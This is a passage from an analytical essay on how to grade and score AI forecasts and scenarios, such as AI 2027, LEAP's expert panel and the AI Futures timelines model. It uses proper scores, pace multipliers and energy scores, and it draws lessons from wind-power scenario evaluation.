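Todd gives two reasons for his slow forecasts, which correspond to the two readings. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large on a logarithmic curve as a rise from 10% to 20%. The uncertainty about the trend was reasonable at the time, but the mistake about the curve would have biased any forecast of a benchmark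 with low scores. He says that he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

Superforecasters also seem to have shifted toward expecting faster progress. In 2022, they gave much lower probabilities to fast AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by the spring of 2026, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years before the experts' date. Their median date for AGI, 2047, was also earlier than the experts'. In 2025, the most common view among superforecasters was that AI would be a "technology of the decade" by 2040. In 2026, the most common view was that it would be a "technology of the century". The people who had missed by the most changed their minds the most, which is not what we would expect if their bias were fixed.

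Dates for AGI are harder to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the median forecast in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047, and leaves open whether the researchers were learning or following the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2047 forecast fits the habit because it came from a 2023 survey, 24 years earlier, but the change could also be a sensible response to AI progress between the surveys.

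Slow adjustment explains the whole record better than either reading alone. Suppose progress speeds up and forecasters close only half the gap between their assumed pace and the true one each year. They will underestimate AI several times in a row, by less each time, and then stop unless progress speeds up again. For the first few surveys, their errors would look like a lasting bias, even though a single change in pace had started them. The 5% forecast of mid-2026 fits this explanation poorly because the error was large and late, but it concerned a single event with almost no trend to extend.

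LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks should provide a test soon. Todd thought AI was on track to reach a six-hour task length by the end of 2026. If so, even with a doubling time of a full year, AI would go from six hours to eight in about five months, well before the median date of either group. That would be another underestimate, made after four years of warnings, and it would strengthen the case for a bias. But it would add much less than evidence from a new period, because the panel made this forecast in the same survey as the 3.4-hour forecast, which AI had almost reached before the survey closed, and probably based both on the same view of the pace.

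## Grading and scoring AI scenarios

Some AI forecasts describe a course of events without giving probabilities. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which an invented company fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and has built superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy and made the story as concrete as they could, but presented it as one of many possible futures.

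A proper score needs a probability for what happened, and the story in *AI 2027* doesn't have one. Its writers did publish numerical forecasts in appendices, which people can score in the usual way. A scenario can be a good forecast even if nearly every detail is more likely false than true, and the writers knew that the story's details were unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the story's AIs adopt.

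A single story may also show faster progress than its writers expect. When AI 2027 came out, 2027 was the writers' most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median dates were later. They wrote the story one period at a time, which can produce such a gap. Suppose AGI requires five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A writer who picks the likelier length at every step gets a five-year story, which has a probability of only 8%. The median and the most likely total are both nine years.

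### Why counting hits misleads

The obvious way to check a scenario is to list its claims and count how many came true. One public tracker follows 53 claims from AI 2027. If the writers had thought each claim 80% likely, the probability that all 53 come true would depend almost entirely on how the claims are related.

| Assumption about the 53 claims | All come true | Typical number of hits |
|---|---|---|
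| Independent | 0.000007 | 37 to 48 |
| Common driver | 0.27 | About 52, or about 4 |
| Fully dependent | 0.80 | 53 or 0 |

In the middle row, there is an 80% chance that AI moves at the scenario's pace. If it does, each claim has a 98% chance of coming true. Otherwise, each has an 8% chance. The expected number of hits is 42.4 in every row, but a count near 42 would almost never happen when the claims share a common driver. A count of 52 would therefore be weak evidence of skill, because a single correct guess about pace could have produced it.

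The percentage also depends on which claims go into the denominator. In a 2026 snapshot, the tracker listed 14 claims as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Counting the first three groups as successes gives 51% of all claims, compared with 26% if only confirmed claims count. Leaving out the claims that were not yet testable raises the 51% to 61%, and also leaving out the emerging ones raises it to 87%.

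The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next year. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Giving half credit for the partial hits raises the success rate from 48% to 57%. Publishing the misses is commendable, but neither rate shows how good the forecasts were, because that also depends on how likely each prediction was to come true. Getting 33 hits would be excellent if each prediction had a 30% chance, but terrible if each had an 80% chance. Counting hits also rewards forecasters for adding safe predictions.

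Attaching even rough probabilities removes most of these problems. In each of five areas, including mathematics and video, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives AI about an 80% chance of doing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. Each prediction then has a Brier score of 0.04 if the likelier outcome occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. If any AI that can do the harder task can also do the easier one, each pair is a small joint forecast: 20% for both tasks, 60% for only the easier one and 20% for neither.

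The scorecards for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, show how much a score depends on the grader. In March 2026, a reviewer called AI revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because he had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous figure was about $60 billion. The deadline was still months away, and by Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July.

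A second scorecard, published two years after the essay, covered eight predictions: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The prediction that open-source AI would fade was graded wrong because open models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. A reader objected that investors clearly still thought the leading companies had a lasting advantage. The grader replied that this was a different claim from the prediction, but accepted that the miss was not huge. Most usefully, the grader stated in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict.

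### How fast reality moved compared with AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded how fast AI was progressing compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means that AI is progressing as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For the quantitative predictions, they estimated that progress overall was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

That figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Aggregating by category gave between 58% and 66%, but the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do with it.

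In a hypothetical example, if the seven computing predictions had an average pace of 96% and the other eight had 56%, the mean over all 15 would be 75%. If those eight fell into three categories that each averaged 56%, the mean over the four categories would be 66%. Weighting the categories equally makes sense because the seven predictions about computing power probably share most of their errors.

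Some of the individual results were far apart:

| Measure | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time received two grades because there were two versions of the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical simulation from the writers' April 2025 model, chosen to match the scenario's dates. It was only 0.66 times the predicted pace, or about a third too slow, when compared with the curve they had published on a graph, which contained an error. A forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by saving the exact numbers on the day of publication.

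### Converting a pace into dates

AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In its scenario, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the period would start after $21/0.65 = 32$ months, in December 2027, and end after $33/0.65 = 51$ months, in July 2029.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
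| 65% (February's overall figure) | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% (mean of individual predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% (median of individual predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average therefore moves the projected date of superintelligence by a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo also thought that computing power and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly in later years. Adjusting for this slower growth with a newer model moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

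The division assumes that the delay grows in proportion to time. Over the ten months to February 2026, a pace of 65% amounts to a delay of 3.5 months. If that delay stayed fixed, the same data would put superintelligence in April 2028 instead of July 2029. A fixed delay is the better assumption if the scenario started from the wrong level but had the right growth rate.

They did make that kind of mistake about how much AI speeds up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts called this speed-up the most important part of the forecast and noted that its grade was only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the writers had since lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, so the speed-up was lower throughout but had grown about as fast as expected. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scenario has AI speeding up research by 10% at the start and 22% at the end. If the true figures are 0% and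 12%, the scenario predicted the growth exactly. But measured from the scenario's starting point, the speed-up has risen by only 2 of the predicted 12 percentage points, which gives a pace of 17%.

The overall pace also changed. A note from July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. If AI covered 6.5 months of the scenario in the first ten months (65%) and 12 in the first 16 (75%), then it covered 5.5 in the six months between, a pace of 92%.

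The graders removed old predictions in August, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, which may explain some of this increase. The SWE-Bench miss was among those removed, so the average could have risen even if AI had made no progress. Removing outdated measures is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but judging the original forecast requires using the same list every time.

### What a pace multiplier hides

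A pace multiplier is a common driver fitted after the fact. Let $s_i(t)$ be the scenario's value for measure $i$ after $t$ months, and $Y_i(t)$ the actual value. The grader looks for a single number $k$ that makes

$$Y_i(t) = s_i(kt) + \varepsilon_i$$

hold with small errors $\varepsilon_i$. This is a sensible summary if the scenario describes the right developments at the wrong speed. It avoids treating fifteen late predictions as fifteen separate mistakes, and it helps readers adjust the remaining dates.

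A scenario has an average pace even if it gets the relations between developments wrong. Suppose four measures in one scenario all move at 65% of the predicted pace, while four in another move at 120%, 110%, 20% and 10%. Both average 65%. Changing the speed would correct the first scenario but not the second, which is wrong about which developments happen together. Publishing the spread of the individual paces would show the difference.

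Averaging paces can also hide delays. If two milestones are due after 10 months but arrive after 5 and 20, their paces are 2 and 0.5. Their average pace of 1.25 looks fast, although they arrived 2.5 months late on average.

Grading each part of a forecast separately is more informative. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at a 2020 model in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would become affordable. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and a later report card checked that version's inputs against data. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computation. But Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the expected rate compounds to a factor of about 4 and the actual rate to a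 factor of 243. Grading the whole model by a single pace would not have identified this assumption as the source of the error.

Qualitative claims usually don't have a pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. By August, they found the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the mid-2026 section less accurate. In the mid-2026 section, China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, which they thought had not happened.

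The graders, who had also written the scenario, were less sure how to grade its claim that the leading company can defend itself against criminal groups and insiders. They doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level of security, because the companies' own AI agents could still cause breaches, but thought the claim looked more accurate if it covered only the theft of model weights. People are poorly placed to settle such questions about their own scenarios. Independent graders with written rules would make the result more convincing.

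The largest error hidden by the average concerned AI's effect on AI research. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used new estimates from METR to calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. That was five months ahead of the scenario, although the closely related speed-up measure had received the lowest grade in February and overall progress had been behind schedule in August. METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3. If the estimate is roughly right, readers who had delayed every date in AI 2027 by a third would have been badly wrong about the speed-up in AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario.

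### Turning a story into a forecast

Writers can make a scenario scoreable by publishing in advance a probability distribution for $k$ and the typical size of the errors $\varepsilon_i$. Suppose they give a 30% chance to a pace below 0.5, 40% to a pace between 0.5 and 0.8, and 30% to anything faster. With February's figure of 65%, the forecast's logarithmic score would be $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$. August's range of 70–90% includes 0.8, so the score would be 0.92 or 1.20 depending on how the graders calculate the pace, and they would have to fix the formula beforehand.

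A computer can also draw thousands of values for $k$ and the errors, and turn each draw into a set of benchmark scores, revenues and dates. Because the measures share a common driver, they tend to be early or late together in the resulting ensemble. Organisers can then apply the energy score to the ensemble. The story still helps explain how one development leads to another, but readers no longer have to treat it as the forecast.

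Another approach is to publish several scenarios with a probability for each. The scenarios have to cover every possibility without overlapping, which detailed stories don't do. Organisers can instead define the scenarios by ranges of a measurable quantity, or ask which scenario comes closest to what happened, but then someone has to judge what "closest" means.

### The expert panel's three scenarios

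The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, received three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. They covered what AI can do reliably and at reasonable cost, not how widely people use it.

In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews at the level of a good PhD student but rarely solves difficult problems in new ways. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots can slowly load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario lies between them.

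The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. However, Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the experts had forecast what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and one who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%.

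In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the writer titotal gives an example that shows how far apart the two quantities can be. An expert believes that rapid progress has a probability of 23%. This expert also thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

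$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 = 0.36.$$

If 90% and 20% are instead the shares of panelists who would choose "rapid" in each case, the expected share is also 36%. The Institute scores the answers by squared error, so 36% is the best answer for this expert. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%.

The same formula can be used in reverse. If experts expect a share $s_1$ of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and a share $s_0$ when it isn't, an answer of $s$ implies a probability of

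$$p = \frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}.$$

With shares of 90% and 20%, the reported 23% implies a 4% probability of rapid progress, while with shares of 60% and 5% it implies 33%. The published answer is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about AI. The average is even harder to interpret because some respondents misread the question, and at least one superforecaster said so publicly.

The Institute corrected its wording by early December 2025, but its researcher Ezra Karger defended the question, arguing that researchers can score a vote but not a private opinion, and that the panel's judgement is more trustworthy than any one member's. These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but they don't rule out asking other questions too. The writer titotal suggests also asking for the probability of each scenario, and for the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it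 occurred. If experts also estimated the share that would choose "rapid" if progress weren't rapid, researchers could use the formula to check whether each expert's answers are consistent.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already very ambitious and that, with no option for near stagnation, the survey might have pushed people's answers upwards. One of the survey's authors replied that "best match" also covers slower progress, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Progress since then has weakened the objection for mathematics, though not necessarily for household robots. By November 2026, AI had solved two Millennium Prize problems, which goes well beyond the slow scenario, where AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways.

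The three scenarios assume that AI capabilities mostly advance in step. A world with superhuman mathematics and clumsy robots would fit none of them well. Panelists will have to decide in 2030 which skills count most, so a forecaster could predict every capability correctly and still misjudge the vote. Separate questions about mathematics, software and robots would show how well forecasters understand how these capabilities are related.

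### Lessons from wind power

Electricity companies have used sets of scenarios for years. A power grid has to stay in balance from hour to hour, so its operators need to know how wind farm output might change over the next few days, not just how much power to expect at each hour. Girard and Pinson (2014), in *Diagnostic approaches for scenarios of short-term wind power generation*, compared several sets of 51 simulated trajectories of up to 72 hours. Their presentation draws on the 2012 article *Evaluating the quality of scenarios of short-term wind power generation*.

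Three of the sets had the same marginal forecast for every hour but linked the hours differently. One followed the runs of a weather model. The other two used a statistical formula in which the correlation between two hours fades as they get further apart, slowly in one set and quickly in the other. When the correlation fades quickly, the simulated output fluctuates much more than real wind power does.

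| Set of trajectories | Energy score | Energy score of the changes between time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weather model | 1.130 | 0.603 |
| Formula, slow fading | 1.146 | 0.613 |
| Formula, quick fading | 1.164 | 0.771 |

The unrealistic set was only 3% worse than the weather model on the ordinary energy score, but 28% worse when Girard and Pinson scored the changes between neighbouring time steps. The average scores had standard errors of about 0.01, so the second difference is far too large to be due to chance. The other two sets were hard to tell apart on either score.

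Girard and Pinson also used Brier scores to check forecasts of events that matter to grid operators, such as a wind farm's output varying by at least half its capacity within a 12-hour window. For this event, the weather-model and slow-fading sets distinguished risky periods from calm ones equally well, but their probabilities were not equally reliable.

The AI equivalent of a sudden change in wind power is a takeoff, a rapid rise in capability once AI does most AI research. Two forecasters could agree on the distribution of capability in 2028 and in 2030 and still disagree about whether it will rise smoothly or in one jump. Scoring the change from year to year, or the event "capability rises by more than a set amount within 12 months", would capture this disagreement, which scoring only each year's level would miss.

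### Scoring simulated AI trajectories

The AI Futures Project already produces suitable trajectories. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a simulation of when AI will reach milestones such as an automated coder and superintelligence. The simulation put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did.

In a simple forecast from August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months. An automated coder would arrive when the speed-up reached 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19 = 4.25$ doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would move the date up to November 2027. Drawing many values for each assumption produces an ensemble of trajectories.

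Each trajectory also gives a speed-up for every month before the milestone. In the first one, it is 3 after five months and 5 after ten, so scoring can begin long before anyone builds an automated coder. But the speed-up is hard to measure. In one study, METR found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 and warned that these figures were probably too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the milestone by a year. The AI Futures Project would need to specify which measurement it will use before scoring its forecasts.

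A workable procedure for the full model has five steps:

1. On publication day, save every trajectory and its weight.
2. Choose a few measures with reliable data, such as revenue and task length, and the dates on which to check them.
3. Take logarithms of quantities that grow by multiplication, and divide each by a typical error fixed in advance.
4. Calculate the energy score for the levels and for the changes between dates, and Brier scores for one or two important events.
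5. Compare the results with those of a simple trend and of a shuffled version of the ensemble.

The weights matter because forecasters don't always accept the model's output. Brendan Halstead, one of its developers, thought that it was too confident in giving an automated coder a probability of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He preferred 60% and 80%. In a simplified version of his adjustment, every trajectory that arrives before 2030 has its weight multiplied by 0.86, those from 2030 to 2034 keep their weight, and later ones count double. With weights $w_i$ that sum to one, the energy score becomes

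$$\sum_i w_i \lVert x_i - y \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert.$$

The shuffling test also needs an adjustment when milestones have a fixed order. Suppose an automated coder arrives in 2027, 2029, 2031 or 2033, and AI that outperforms top experts always follows a year later. Shuffling the two dates separately would put the more advanced AI first in 37.5% of pairs, which makes no sense. Shuffling the first date and the length of the gap is better because it removes only the relation between early arrival and fast takeoff.

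Published percentiles allow a simpler check of forecasts for a single milestone. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each gave the dates by which they thought an automated coder had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The table shows their pinball losses if the automated coder arrived in January 2030, Lifland's median date. The loss in the last column uses the logarithm of the waiting time from August 2026.

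| Forecaster | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Loss in years | Loss on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027, November 2027, April 2030 | 1.41 | 0.74 |
| Halstead | January 2027, January 2029, January 2050 | 2.80 | 0.59 |
| Lifland | June 2027, January 2030, October 2070 | 4.33 | 0.40 |

Lifland ranks last when loss is measured in years and first when it is measured on a logarithmic scale. His 90% date is 2070, and the distance to that date makes up almost all of his loss in years. Both scores are proper, but the logarithmic one seems more sensible here because the difference between 2028 and 2030 matters far more to most users than the difference between 2060 and 2070.

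### A test of the model in November

In August, Kokotajlo took some encouragement from the agreement between three methods of estimating when an automated coder would arrive. One used task length, another programmers' speed-up, and the third company revenue. All three relied on his own guesses about the inputs and shared most of the same model, though he called them independent. The model's developers acknowledged that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. If the methods' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the three together would provide about as much information as 1.15 independent estimates.

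METR's estimate arrived less than three months later. Even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the developers', AI had less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026. This probability is a reasonable test of the model, because if the forecast were correct, an outcome would fall that far into its upper tail less than 4% of the time. It isn't a proper score, because the threshold is the value that analysts later observed.

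Lifland and colleagues then kept only the trajectories that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. When they also required the trajectories to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast became slower, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was less steep than in most of the trajectories they had first kept.

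Filtering a joint forecast is a sound way to obtain a conditional one if the model is right. But out of 1,000 simulations, fewer than 40 survive the first filter, and those come from unusual combinations of inputs. Because the observed speed-up was so unlikely under the model, it is also evidence against the model. Someone who had given the model a 90% probability of being right, and thought the alternative gave the speed-up a 40% chance, should now give the model only about 47%. The developers seem to accept this, since they began looking for what had gone wrong and also used several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

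In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the step from automated research to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. In the model, the second milestone follows from more AI research. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slower progress usually think this milestone also depends on other things, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research, so they give these people no reason to change their minds about what comes after it.

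Two forecasters can agree about when one milestone will arrive but disagree about how much a second depends on it. One might give the second milestone a 90% chance of following within a year of the first, and the other might give it 30%. Their scores will be the same until the first milestone arrives. Similarly, a high grade for AI 2027's predictions about 2025 supports the scenario's later events only if fast progress in 2025 makes them more likely, and sceptics of the later events often deny that it does.

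### Scenarios that depend on assumptions

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub collected projections of the epidemic under several sets of assumptions, and its evaluators scored those whose assumptions came close to what happened. This is fair to modellers, who should not lose points because a government chose a different policy from the one they were told to assume.

The same approach would work for AI. An organiser could ask for projections of benchmark results assuming that computing power for the largest training runs doubles, triples or quadruples each year. If it grows by a factor of 2.9, evaluators would score the projection for tripling. They have to choose that projection by comparing assumed with actual growth, without looking at the benchmark results. If they chose the projection closest to the actual results, modellers would gain by making their projections as different as possible.

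If computing power grew sixfold, none of the projections would count and the evaluators could not judge the modellers' skill in that period, so some extreme assumptions are worth including. The evaluators should also ask for the probability of each assumption, because two modellers with identical projections may disagree about which assumption will hold.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters decided that all their dates would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They thought this was more informative than guessing how much governments or companies might slow it down. But it will be hard to tell whether this condition has held. If an automated coder hasn't arrived by 2032, supporters of the forecast could blame a safety rule, a shortage of chips or a company's decision to delay a release, and critics could reply that none of these made much difference. A measurable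 condition would prevent that argument. The forecasts could assume, for example, that no government halts the training of leading models for more than three months and that computing power at least doubles every year.
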